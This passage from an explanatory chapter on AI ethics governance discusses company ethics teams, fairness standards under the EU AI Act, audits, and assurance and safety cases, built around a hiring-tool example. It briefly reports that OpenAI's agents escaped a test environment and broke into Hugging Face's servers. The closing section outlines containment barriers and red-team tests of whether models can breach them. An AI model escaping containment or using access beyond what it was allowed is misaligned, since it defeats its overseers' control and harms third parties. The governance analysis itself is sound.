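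Ethics specialists inside companies report similar limits. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, including engineers, product managers and researchers. These specialists had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't interfere with anyone's work, while a fix may delay a launch. One had helped add a fairness measure to the company's testing platform but found that "having people take action on it is another" matter. Another, at a company that already had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, joined a major project three months before release and learned that it did not matter what the ethics team found.

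The specialists were most successful when they could present a concern as a legal risk, a product defect or a way out of a public relations crisis. Other concerns rarely got priority, which is why Ahlawat and her co-authors call the result a "minimum viable ethics". At the hiring company, an ethics team could probably get the false positive rates fixed if a regulator had started to ask about them, but it would find it harder to argue that rejected applicants deserve an explanation that no law requires.

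Some interviewees who lacked authority did not want it. Many thought their job was to inform product teams, and one said it was right for product managers to make the final decision because they also have to consider cost and usefulness. This is a fair objection to just giving engineers or ethicists a veto. A veto would give them the power to decide, but it would not establish that a developer has a better right than an applicant or an elected government to say what counts as fair.

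Employees can gain power by acting together. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's work on AI for American military drones, and the project halted. Orr and Davis describe the episode as an anomaly, because the objection was so clear and the company so responsive. Employees are unlikely to organize on that scale over a disagreement about error rates in a hiring tool.

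### Independence and the OpenAI dismissals

Some engineers are more independent than most employees because they can quit and easily find other work. The interviewee who quit over the insurance software recalled that during the 2008 financial crisis, every developer he knew found a new job within a week or two. He thought this gave developers a special duty to be stubborn about ethics. Others in the same study had children to support, or visas that would force them to leave the United States if they quit and did not quickly find another job.

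A recent dispute at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, involved people whose whole job was safety. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. In October, after news of the dismissals came out, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides.

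OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the researchers had done. The company also denied having abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

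Korbak said he was told he had been fired for the way he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that he, Korbak and Wang had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, they wrote that they had kept to the working norms of the time. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

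The public statements do not establish which account is true. OpenAI has an interest in denying that it punished dissent, and the researchers have an interest in clearing their names. Companies also have legitimate reasons to control sensitive information, especially after a security failure. The dispute was about contact with an outside evaluator, not a design decision, and one case cannot show how often employers punish developers for ethical objections.

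Both sides agree that OpenAI decided whether its researchers had dealt properly with an outside body, and could end their employment if it thought they had not. Staff in that position are not independent, even if their employer treats them well and dismissed their colleagues for good reason. The researchers also said they worried that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is plausible, since people who cannot tell which conduct is safe tend to be cautious, but nobody has published a measurement of it.

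Engineers' judgement can lack independence even without any threat. One of Orr and Davis's interviewees admitted that developers weigh trade-offs in the light of their own experience rather than impartially. Another said that data scientists are told to maximise profit or clicks and treat this as their ethical framework, so a company's advertisements may end up on a neo-Nazi website that nobody meant to support.

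### Who else could do the judging

Even if developers often judge badly, the argument against letting them judge succeeds only if someone else would do better. The least disruptive remedy is to train engineers. Training may make them more competent, but most of it teaches them to recognise ethical issues, which they already do fairly well. Widder and colleagues cite a survey of 115 university courses on technology ethics, which found that the courses mainly taught this skill and that fewer than a quarter covered the commercial pressures under which companies deal with ethical issues. Widder and colleagues would add lessons in negotiating and in organising with coworkers. Unless engineers also gain power, better training could just make them more aware of harm they cannot prevent. Several of the study's interviewees described anxiety or depression after failing to stop something.

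An ethicist on the team is practised in weighing principles, but usually has the same employer as the rest of the team. Several of the specialists whom Ahlawat and her co-authors interviewed lost their jobs in layoffs, and one said their teams' work could be "wiped out overnight". Ethicists also depend on developers for access to products. One specialist had to write scripts to collect a product's outputs for an audit, because the product team had not provided a suitable way to test it.

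Ethics boards can be more independent if their members work elsewhere, although a company that appoints and pays them still has some influence. Outside members tend to know the product less well, and a board that meets every few months cannot review the hundreds of small decisions made between meetings. A board also needs real power, which Google's short-lived advisory council did not have. Giving a board a veto would slow down releases and require the company to share confidential data and code.

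The people a system affects have the best claim to be heard, and they know things developers do not, such as what it is like to be rejected without an explanation. But consulting them takes time and money, and companies can reach the people they hired more easily than those they rejected. Applicants will also disagree. Applicants in group A who are confident that they are suitable have little reason to care about false positives, while less confident ones might welcome a tool that produces more of them. Somebody must still decide between them, and a company can ignore what it heard.

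Legislatures have the strongest claim to authority, since voters can remove them and their rules bind every competitor. A company that spends a month correcting its hiring tool then has less reason to fear losing sales to one that did not. An interviewee in Orr and Davis's study also noted that once a moral position is law, a chief executive does not need to defend it to shareholders. However, laws take years to pass, industries lobby over them, and a majority may neglect a minority's interests. People may also attempt no more than the law requires, like the practitioner who considered ethics nice to think about once the legal question was settled.

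### Judgements that rules leave to engineers

Engineers would still have to make ethical judgements under any of these arrangements. Suppose a legislature required hiring tools to miss the same share of suitable applicants in every group. The company's tool appears to comply because it misses 20% of suitable applicants in each group. But its developers had to decide who counted as suitable, and they relied on managers' ratings.

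If managers had underrated people from group B, a test based on work samples might show that 300 of them were suitable instead of 200, and that the tool had recommended 180 of those 300. The tool would then be missing 40% of the suitable people in group B. If the figures for group A stayed the same, the tool would be illegal under one definition of suitability and legal under the other. The legislature could add a definition, but developers would still have to decide which work samples to use, how to treat applicants who did not finish the test, and how large a gap could be due to chance.

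This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep engineers out of ethics altogether, but it does not show that engineers should have the final say. Junior doctors make judgements all day, and a hospital can still require a consultant to approve the serious ones. Similarly, a company could let its developers choose a definition of suitability, require them to record it and the alternatives they rejected, and give someone outside the team the power to overrule them. That reviewer, whether a board member, a regulator or an auditor, would need competence, authority and independence too.

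The reviewer would also depend on the developers, because nobody can overrule a decision that looks like a routine technical setting and isn't recorded. Developers therefore need to know enough to recognise which decisions to refer to the reviewer, and need enough protection to do so when their manager would rather they didn't.

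## Turning ethical principles into standards

A reviewer with the power to overrule developers needs criteria for judging their work, which a published standard can provide. How much the standard helps depends on what it regulates. In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) mention both ISO 13482, which sets safety requirements for personal care robots, and the ISO 9000 family, which covers how organisations manage quality. A company could follow ISO 9000 and still make a mediocre robot, because only ISO 13482 applies to the robot itself. AI ethics also has process standards, which prescribe steps for a team to take while building a system.

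### Standards for the product

A product standard for hiring tools could require false positive rates to differ by no more than five percentage points between groups. The tool in the example, with rates of 20% and 5%, would fail. If the standard instead required recommendations to be equally reliable for both groups, the same tool would pass. The standard's writers would therefore have to decide which measure matters more.

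ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 international technical report on bias, leaves that decision open. It describes several measures of fairness, including equal error rates and equal selection rates, but requires none of them. The 80% rule from the first example sets a numerical threshold. American federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring, but a tool could pass it with very unequal error rates.

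### IEEE 7000 and the design process

IEEE 7000-2021 applies to the design of any system, with or without AI. An organisation that follows it begins by describing how people would use the system and whom it would affect. It then asks some of those people which values are at stake, using questions about benefits and harms, effects on people's character, and duties. The organisation ranks the values and turns them into "ethical value requirements", which are conditions that the system or the people running it must meet. Designers treat possible failure to meet each requirement as a risk and look for ways to reduce it. Throughout, the organisation keeps records that let a reader trace a design feature back to the value behind it.

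The hiring company would therefore have to consult people before choosing a measure of fairness. Applicants might say they most fear being turned down for a job they could do well. The company could record this as a value, require the tool to miss the same share of suitable people in each group, and test for it. The tool would pass because it misses 20% of suitable people in both groups.

A company applying IEEE 7000 chooses whom to consult, how to rank their answers and what figure to write into the requirement. Another company might consult mostly employers and rank reliable recommendations first, and both would conform, because the standard does not determine which error rate to equalise.

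The European Commission's design guidance supplies six values in advance, while IEEE 7000 leaves organisations to find out which values matter. IEEE 7000 also gives an outsider something more concrete to check, because a company with no record of consulting anyone has not followed the standard, however good its tool is.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the bodies that certify it

ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard published in December 2023, requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and set objectives. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to address them, and assess how the systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It must also keep records, audit itself, have managers review the results, and correct failures. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as where data came from and how staff can report concerns, and the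 organisation must justify any it leaves out.

Within this structure, the organisation sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept. The hiring company could promise fair treatment in its policy and define it as equally reliable recommendations. It could record the gap in false positive rates in its impact assessment, and a manager could accept the gap and sign the record. The standard would allow all of this. If the policy required a yearly comparison of error rates and nobody made one, an outside auditor could report a failure. A certifier therefore has much stronger grounds for objecting when a company breaks its own rules than when those rules are lenient. As with IEEE 7000, the company chooses which error rate to use.

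A certificate also means little if the certifier does not understand AI or has a stake in the result. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which bars them from certifying a system they recently helped a client design. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements on what auditors must know about AI and how much time they should allow for an audit. Accreditation bodies can check certifiers against both standards. But even an expert, impartial certifier would still check the hiring company against ISO/IEC 42001, and so largely against the company's own definition of fairness.

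### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

Following a standard is usually voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act gives some standards a legal effect. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as a high-risk use. The hiring company would be a "provider", meaning it develops the tool and puts it on the market. Among other things, providers of high-risk systems must check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. The Act does not specify a measure of fairness or a maximum gap between groups.

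Since 1985, European legislators have written "essential requirements" into law and left the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies draft at the European Commission's request. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and anyone may comment during a public enquiry. The Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

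Once the Commission has cited a standard, authorities must presume that a system which conforms to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that suspects the hiring tool would have to show that it breaks the law. Providers may interpret the Act for themselves instead of using the standards, but they then do not get the presumption, as the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* explains.

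The presumption is separate from the question of who checks the system. Under Article 43 of the Act, providers assess themselves for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment. The hiring company would write technical documentation, check the tool against the Act and sign a declaration of conformity without an outside body, whether or not it had used a harmonised standard. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedure for those products, which often involves an outside assessor.

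Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a provider the presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Replying to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that it had considered the standard for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, and had found it unsuitable, partly because the standard and the Act understand risk differently. ISO defines risk broadly as the effect of uncertainty, which could include a threat to a company's sales, while the Act is concerned with the probability and severity of harm.

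### The new dates and the missing standards

The standards are late. The European Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes heated debates among hundreds of experts over working methods, participation rules and governance, as well as a tension between speed and technical quality.

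Legislators responded by delaying the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. The requirements for the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because she thinks they mainly gave the EU more time.

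The amendment also affects the conflict between privacy and the prevention of bias. The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases and with strict safeguards, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity in order to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to those that provide or use other AI. An employer that buys the hiring tool could therefore use such data to run its own test where strictly necessary. This specifies the two principles much as Beauchamp and Childress recommend.

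CEN and CENELEC have finished one of the standards that the Commission requested, EN 18286 on quality management systems. The European Parliament's researchers date its publication to October 2026, although Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, already listed it as published in July. The standard will create the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed and cited it. This first finished standard covers the provider's policies and procedures, not how fairly its product performs.

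The Commission's request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Fairness is not one of them, although the work on data deals partly with bias. In July 2026, JTC 21 was still drafting prEN 18283, on "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias". The same data sheet lists 18 documents the committee had already published, including one that sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists. Until the bias standard is final, it is unclear whether its writers will choose a measure for tools like the one in the example.

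Standards writers may find it hard to satisfy the Commission. Its reviewers' checklist calls for clear requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and for tests that others can reproduce. It also warns against interpreting the law. If the bias standard required providers to pick a suitable measure of fairness, it would leave them plenty of room for arbitrary choices. If it required them to equalise false positive rates, it would come close to interpreting what the law means by discrimination.

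### Who may decide what fairness requires

Supporters of standards emphasise that standards make principles checkable. Winfield and Jirotka argue that ethical principles lead to standards, which lead to regulation. They say a standard often structures a principle so that people can evaluate compliance or reduce the risk of harm. They also accept that standards sometimes need backing, either from a law or from governments that buy only compliant products.

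Their best example is transparency. When they wrote, an IEEE group was drafting measurable levels of transparency for users, accident investigators and others. IEEE published these in 2021 as IEEE 7001, with levels from 0 to 5. For users, a low level requires clear documentation, while a higher one requires a system that can explain on request what it has just done. A buyer can now ask for a specific level and test whether a product reaches it, which nobody could do with only a principle of transparency. Winfield chaired the group, so he was defending his own work, but the standard is a real improvement. However, somebody still has to decide how much transparency a particular product needs, because the standard does not set that level.

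Legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to leaving such decisions to standards bodies. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), they argued that these bodies would do much of the real rule-making, though the people in them had little experience of fundamental rights. They also worried that elected politicians would have too little control over the results. The European Parliament may formally object to a standard the Commission has cited, but the Commission decides whether to withdraw it.

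Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt developed the objection in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024). They argue that nobody can apply a concept like fairness without answering hard moral questions, and that a standards committee has two obvious ways to handle these. It can answer them itself, for example by capping the gap in false positive rates at five percentage points, but nobody elected its members to do so. Or it can write down only what people already agree on. Laux and his co-authors studied the history of one major standards body and found that it had usually taken the second approach. Such a standard has to stay vague where people disagree, which leaves the decision to developers. Customers may still find the standard reassuring, even though it settles very little.

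IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 fit the second description well. Both let the hiring company choose its own measure, so their writers largely avoided accusations of exceeding their mandate. But the standards therefore do little to limit the discretion that made the original principles so weak.

In a written reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including fundamental rights in a product safety law might appear to be a new challenge. It added that far more rights experts were taking part than in work on other product safety rules. It has told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical skill and industry knowledge, and that companies are the main users of those specifications.

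Technical knowledge is necessary. Chouldechova's proof, for example, would keep a committee from requiring the impossible. But statisticians have no better claim than applicants to decide which error is worse. The Commission's review is a better answer to the charge that committees lack a mandate, because public officials can refuse to cite a standard. Yet the Commission also considers itself barred from interfering with the technical content of a standard that meets the law's requirements. A choice between error rates looks technical, so officials could easily let it through on those grounds.

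Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a remedy, "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would specify minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to each use would make the moral decision. The hiring company would have to publish the tool's reliability, its two error rates and its recommendation rates for each group. This is practical because a company can always report several measures of fairness, even when it cannot satisfy them all. The weakness is that the person closest to the decision may be the employer, who cares mostly about reliable recommendations. Applicants would gain more if the rules also gave them or their representatives a say.

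Another remedy would be for public institutions to make the choice openly. Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. Following these specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following harmonised standards. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

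### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argued, partly from interviews with more than ten people active in standard-setting, that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other large companies were shaping weak standards while civil society had too few people and too little money. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policy on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic". In July 2025, the group took its dispute with the Commission to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

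The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In the *James Elliott Construction* case of 2016, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In the *Public.Resource.Org* case of 2024, it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the rule of law must therefore apply to the process of writing them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

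The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the right of access does not extend to drafts and minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission did not hold records of the experts' employers, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

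The Commission cited a questionnaire within JTC 21, which found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. This does not settle the complaint, because the total combines groups with very different interests, and an "independent" expert may have corporate clients. Without published affiliations, outsiders cannot check either side's description of the committee.

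The Commission had stronger evidence that other organisations were at least present. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for work on standards of all kinds. But the Commission acknowledged that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

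The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied with the reply. In April 2026, she asked for a meeting to discuss, among other things, whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies (Anjinho, 2026). She closed the case on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjects their work to meaningful review, and is trying to involve civil society more.

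The European Ombudsman nevertheless asked the Commission to encourage the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced this on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The suggestions do not bind the Commission. The finding also did not clear CEN and CENELEC of imbalance, because the Ombudsman can judge only EU institutions, and these are private bodies.

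If the Commission secured everything the complainant wanted, an applicants' group could find out which companies' experts had argued for equal reliability and challenge their reasons before the standard became final. The committee would still make the choice, unless legislators or the Commission made it first.

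## What an audit or an assurance case claims

Even if a standards committee settled on a criterion for hiring tools, someone would still have to show that a particular tool meets it. Accountants do the same task with company accounts, and AI assurance takes much of its structure from accounting.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

ISAE 3000, an international accountancy standard, covers assurance on matters other than past financial statements. The responsible party answers for the subject, an independent practitioner examines it, and the intended users rely on the result. The practitioner gathers evidence, compares the subject with stated criteria and writes a conclusion.

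Suppose the hiring company states that, in the last round, the shares of suitable applicants its tool missed in the two groups differed by no more than five percentage points. The company is the responsible party, an outside firm is the practitioner, and employers and applicants are the intended users. The firm's criterion is the five-point limit, and its evidence is the records of 2,000 applicants. If the firm agrees with the statement, it has confirmed a claim about one error rate in one round, which is much narrower than a claim that the tool is fair.

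ISAE 3000 also requires the practitioner to check that the criteria are suitable, which includes being relevant, complete and neutral. Criteria are incomplete if they omit something that could affect the users' decisions. If the company wanted a report only on how reliable its recommendations are, the firm could object that applicants also need to know how often the tool misses suitable people. This requirement gives accountants a reason to refuse a criterion that only makes the client look good, but it doesn't help them choose between two relevant criteria.

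The practitioner can offer two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the firm does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low and states its conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the company's statement is correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, it does less work, accepts a higher risk, and writes something like "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong." The firm might give limited assurance after questioning the data team and checking that the totals add up. For reasonable assurance, it would probably also rerun the tool on the original applications and trace a sample of suitability ratings back to the managers who gave them. Neither level is a guarantee, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the weaker conclusion for the stronger one.

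### Disagreement over "audit" and "assurance"

Under international accountancy standards, an audit of a company's accounts is one kind of assurance engagement, and it provides what the standards call reasonable assurance. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* uses the words differently. It describes a business audit as a check on a company's statements and records, and assurance as an examination of the processes behind them. For AI, it describes audits as backward-looking, punitive and limited to a system's outcomes, and assurance as covering both outcomes and processes. The paper still counts audits as a major element of assurance.

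Accounting only partly supports this division, because financial auditors also test the controls that produce the figures. Other writers on AI do not follow it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) calls its method an audit, although under this division it would be assurance, because it examines processes, takes place before launch and ends with a plan for repairs.

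### Who audits, and what they examine

In a first-party (internal) audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone else with an interest in the organisation examines it. For example, an employer might inspect the hiring tool before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines the organisation.

Auditors often have to trade access for independence. Raji and colleagues point out that outside auditors may see only a model's outputs, because companies protect training data and earlier versions of the model as trade secrets. Internal auditors can see this material but share an interest with the organisation they examine. A customer can demand access in its contract, but an employer buying a screening tool will probably worry more about unsuitable people reaching interviews than about suitable people screened out before it hears of them.

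The label "third-party" can also overstate independence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* applies it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system. Read literally, that definition would include the hiring company's own audit department, which an accountant would not consider independent.

Audits also differ in what they examine. In 2023 Jakob Mökander and three co-authors proposed auditing large language models at three levels: the organisation that provides the model, the model itself, and the applications people build on it. If the hiring tool runs on another firm's language model, an auditor of the organisation could ask who at that firm is allowed to stop a release. An auditor of the model could test whether it associates certain names with certain jobs. Only an audit of the application would reveal that one employer had set the score needed for an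 interview so high that the tool missed most suitable people in group B.

### Five stages of an internal audit

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed their framework to help a company check a product against its own AI principles before launch. The framework's five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | In the hiring example |
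|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Confirm the product's purpose and principles, and ask whom it could harm | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | The review lists rejected applicants among the people at risk |
| Mapping | Find out who is building the system and how, and start a list of possible failures | Stakeholder map; report on interviews with staff | Interviews reveal that one developer chose the score needed for an interview |
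| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's records and look for gaps | Checklist of records; datasheets; model cards | The datasheet shows that the suitability ratings came from managers |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity | Test results; ethical risk chart | Auditors submit strong applications with unusual career histories and count the rejections |
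| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on remedies | Plan for reducing risks; design history file; summary report | The company must repair or justify the gap in false positive rates |

A model card describes how developers built a model and how well it works for different groups. The list of failures follows a method from safety engineering, in which a team works out how a design could fail and what would happen next. The design history file comes from medical device makers, who must keep evidence of how they controlled the design. An investigator could later use it to reconstruct who approved the hiring tool's interview score and why.

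Raji and colleagues apply the stages to two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The auditors find that nearly 78% of the people in its training data are 45 or younger, and that the booth may not work for people who smile differently, including some autistic people. The company can retrain the model on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use the feature. The other product predicts child abuse. A false positive may separate a family, and a false negative may leave a child in fatal danger. Because of these risks, the audit might end with the company cancelling the project before launch, whereas an audit after launch would be too late to prevent the first harm.

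The framework has no criterion for fairness. Raji and colleagues write that nobody can decide whether false positives or false negatives matter more without stating their values. They also expect engineers to ask how close to equal results for different groups must be, and suggest that thresholds could be developed for this, as safety engineers have done for risk.

### Ethics-based auditing

In 2021, Mökander and Luciano Floridi described ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity may be a company or an AI system, and the auditor may come from inside or outside the organisation.

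An auditor using this method first decides which behaviour to examine and which principles apply. Evidence can come from three kinds of check. A functionality audit examines the reasons behind a system's decisions, a code audit examines the software, and an impact audit examines the effects of its outputs. At the hiring company, these might involve asking what raises an applicant's score, reading the code that turns scores into recommendations, and comparing error rates across groups. The auditor then compares the evidence with the principles and reports any mismatch to people who can act on it. Because the system and its surroundings change, the process has to continue after launch.

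Mökander and Floridi want such audits to be constructive and to consider the whole system of people and software. They expect an audit to show which values an organisation has built into its system, while the organisation remains responsible for choosing them. For the hiring tool, the auditor might report that the company has prioritised equally reliable recommendations, which its published principles do not mention. The company would then have to change the tool, change the principles or explain the choice.

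Burr and Leslie include the internal audit and ethics-based auditing among the methods that "show up on the scene a moment too late" and stay outside development. This criticism better fits an inspection of a finished product, because the internal audit starts with a project's proposal and ethics-based auditing is continuous. But both methods depend on a company having already decided what its principles require, and Burr and Leslie are right that the company should decide this at the start of a project.

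### How an assurance case works

An audit produces a finding, whereas an assurance case sets out the whole argument from the evidence to the claim, so that others can look for its weak points. Assurance cases come from safety engineering. After an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, a public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases, as Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) recall in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. Engineers often draw such cases as diagrams, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below, and the evidence at the bottom.

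Burr and Leslie extend the method to goals such as fairness and call the result ethical assurance. A project team reflects on its goals, acts on them during development, and collects evidence to justify the claim that it has met them. A claim about fairness must identify the system, the setting and the definition of fairness. "This decision support tool is fair" is not enough, because a reader would ask which definition the team had used.

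Each step also needs a warrant, an assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. A knock is good evidence that a friend is at the door only if something links the two, such as her promise to come. Burr and Leslie discuss a hospital tool that ranks patients by urgency. Its developers might claim that it is fair because they trained it under a mathematical fairness constraint, and cite the training results. The missing warrant is that this constraint was reliable and appropriate for those patients. Software tests could help show that it was reliable, but showing that it was appropriate requires an ethical argument.

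Porter and colleagues offer a more detailed template. Its top claim is that using a system for a stated purpose in a stated setting will be ethically acceptable, meaning that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The team lists the benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy for each group, which correspond to the principles of beneficence, non-maleficence and respect for autonomy. It then judges whether these are distributed justly. Transparency supports every part by giving people the information they need to check it.

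The judgement about justice has three steps. First, the team removes unacceptable combinations, such as a group that bears risks and gets no benefit. It then checks that the system will not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and the affected groups, or representatives they trust, adjust the plan until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. For the driverless taxi service that Porter and colleagues use as an example, the agreed plan might require public data on air quality and retraining for drivers who lose their work.

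This deals with trade-offs more directly than most lists of principles do, but much depends on the word "reasonably". A suitable applicant whom the hiring tool rejects would have a good objection if the tool brought people like her no benefit, but a weaker one if human recruiters had missed a larger number of suitable people. Porter and colleagues warn that powerful parties may dominate the discussion, and suggest that participants reason as if they did not know their own position in society. They leave open how much risk of discrimination is tolerable, and present the template as an aid to judgement.

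### A small case for the hiring tool

The hiring company might make this its top claim: "When employers use the tool to choose interviewees for this job, it treats groups A and B fairly, meaning that the share of suitable applicants it misses differs by no more than five percentage points between the groups." For this claim to be true, four smaller claims must also be true.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
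|---|---|---|
| The share of suitable applicants missed is the right thing to compare | Consultation with applicants; a published argument that wrongful rejection is the worst error here | Better reasons for putting another measure first |
| "Suitable" means the same for both groups | Work-sample tests, compared with managers' ratings | Signs that managers underrated people from group B |
| The tool keeps within the five-point limit | Records showing that it missed 100 of 500 suitable people in A and 40 of 200 in B | Too few applicants to rule out a larger gap |
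| It will stay within the limit | Regular tests after launch; a manager with the power to withdraw the tool | A change in the applicants or the software |

The claim about the five-point limit looks secure, since the tool missed 20% in each group, but the evidence is too thin. If we treat these applicants as a random sample of future ones, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

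√(0.2 × 0.8/500 + 0.2 × 0.8/200) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, 6.6 points either way, so the records are compatible with a true gap of six points. A second round of the same size with the same results would reduce the margin to about 4.6 points. Until then, the company should either claim less or collect more data.

More data would not help with the claim about what to compare, because that claim depends on the company's choice of criterion. If the company had defined fairness as equal false positive rates, the same records would refute its top claim, because the rates are 20% and 5%. The company could defend its choice by arguing that wrongful rejection is the worst error for applicants. A critic could reply that an interview is a chance to change an employer's mind, and that unsuitable applicants from B get this chance a quarter as often as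 those from A.

An auditor could confirm that the company consulted applicants and published its argument, but would have to make an ethical judgement to confirm that the argument is right. The assurance case at least records the choice in writing, so that applicants and regulators can challenge it.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives that, if met, make a system safe enough, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. OpenAI adopted safety cases as a goal in September 2026, two months after revealing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns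 by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case. OpenAI published initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, but it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing a framework for them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers the safeguards that such a case would have to defend. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises them. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. Each review evaluates both the model and its safeguards. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it relies on containment and monitoring.

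One claim in a safety case for this stage might be that a model in training cannot reach the internet. The supporting argument would be that three barriers surround the model: limits on its permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a closed network. The evidence would include attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break through them.

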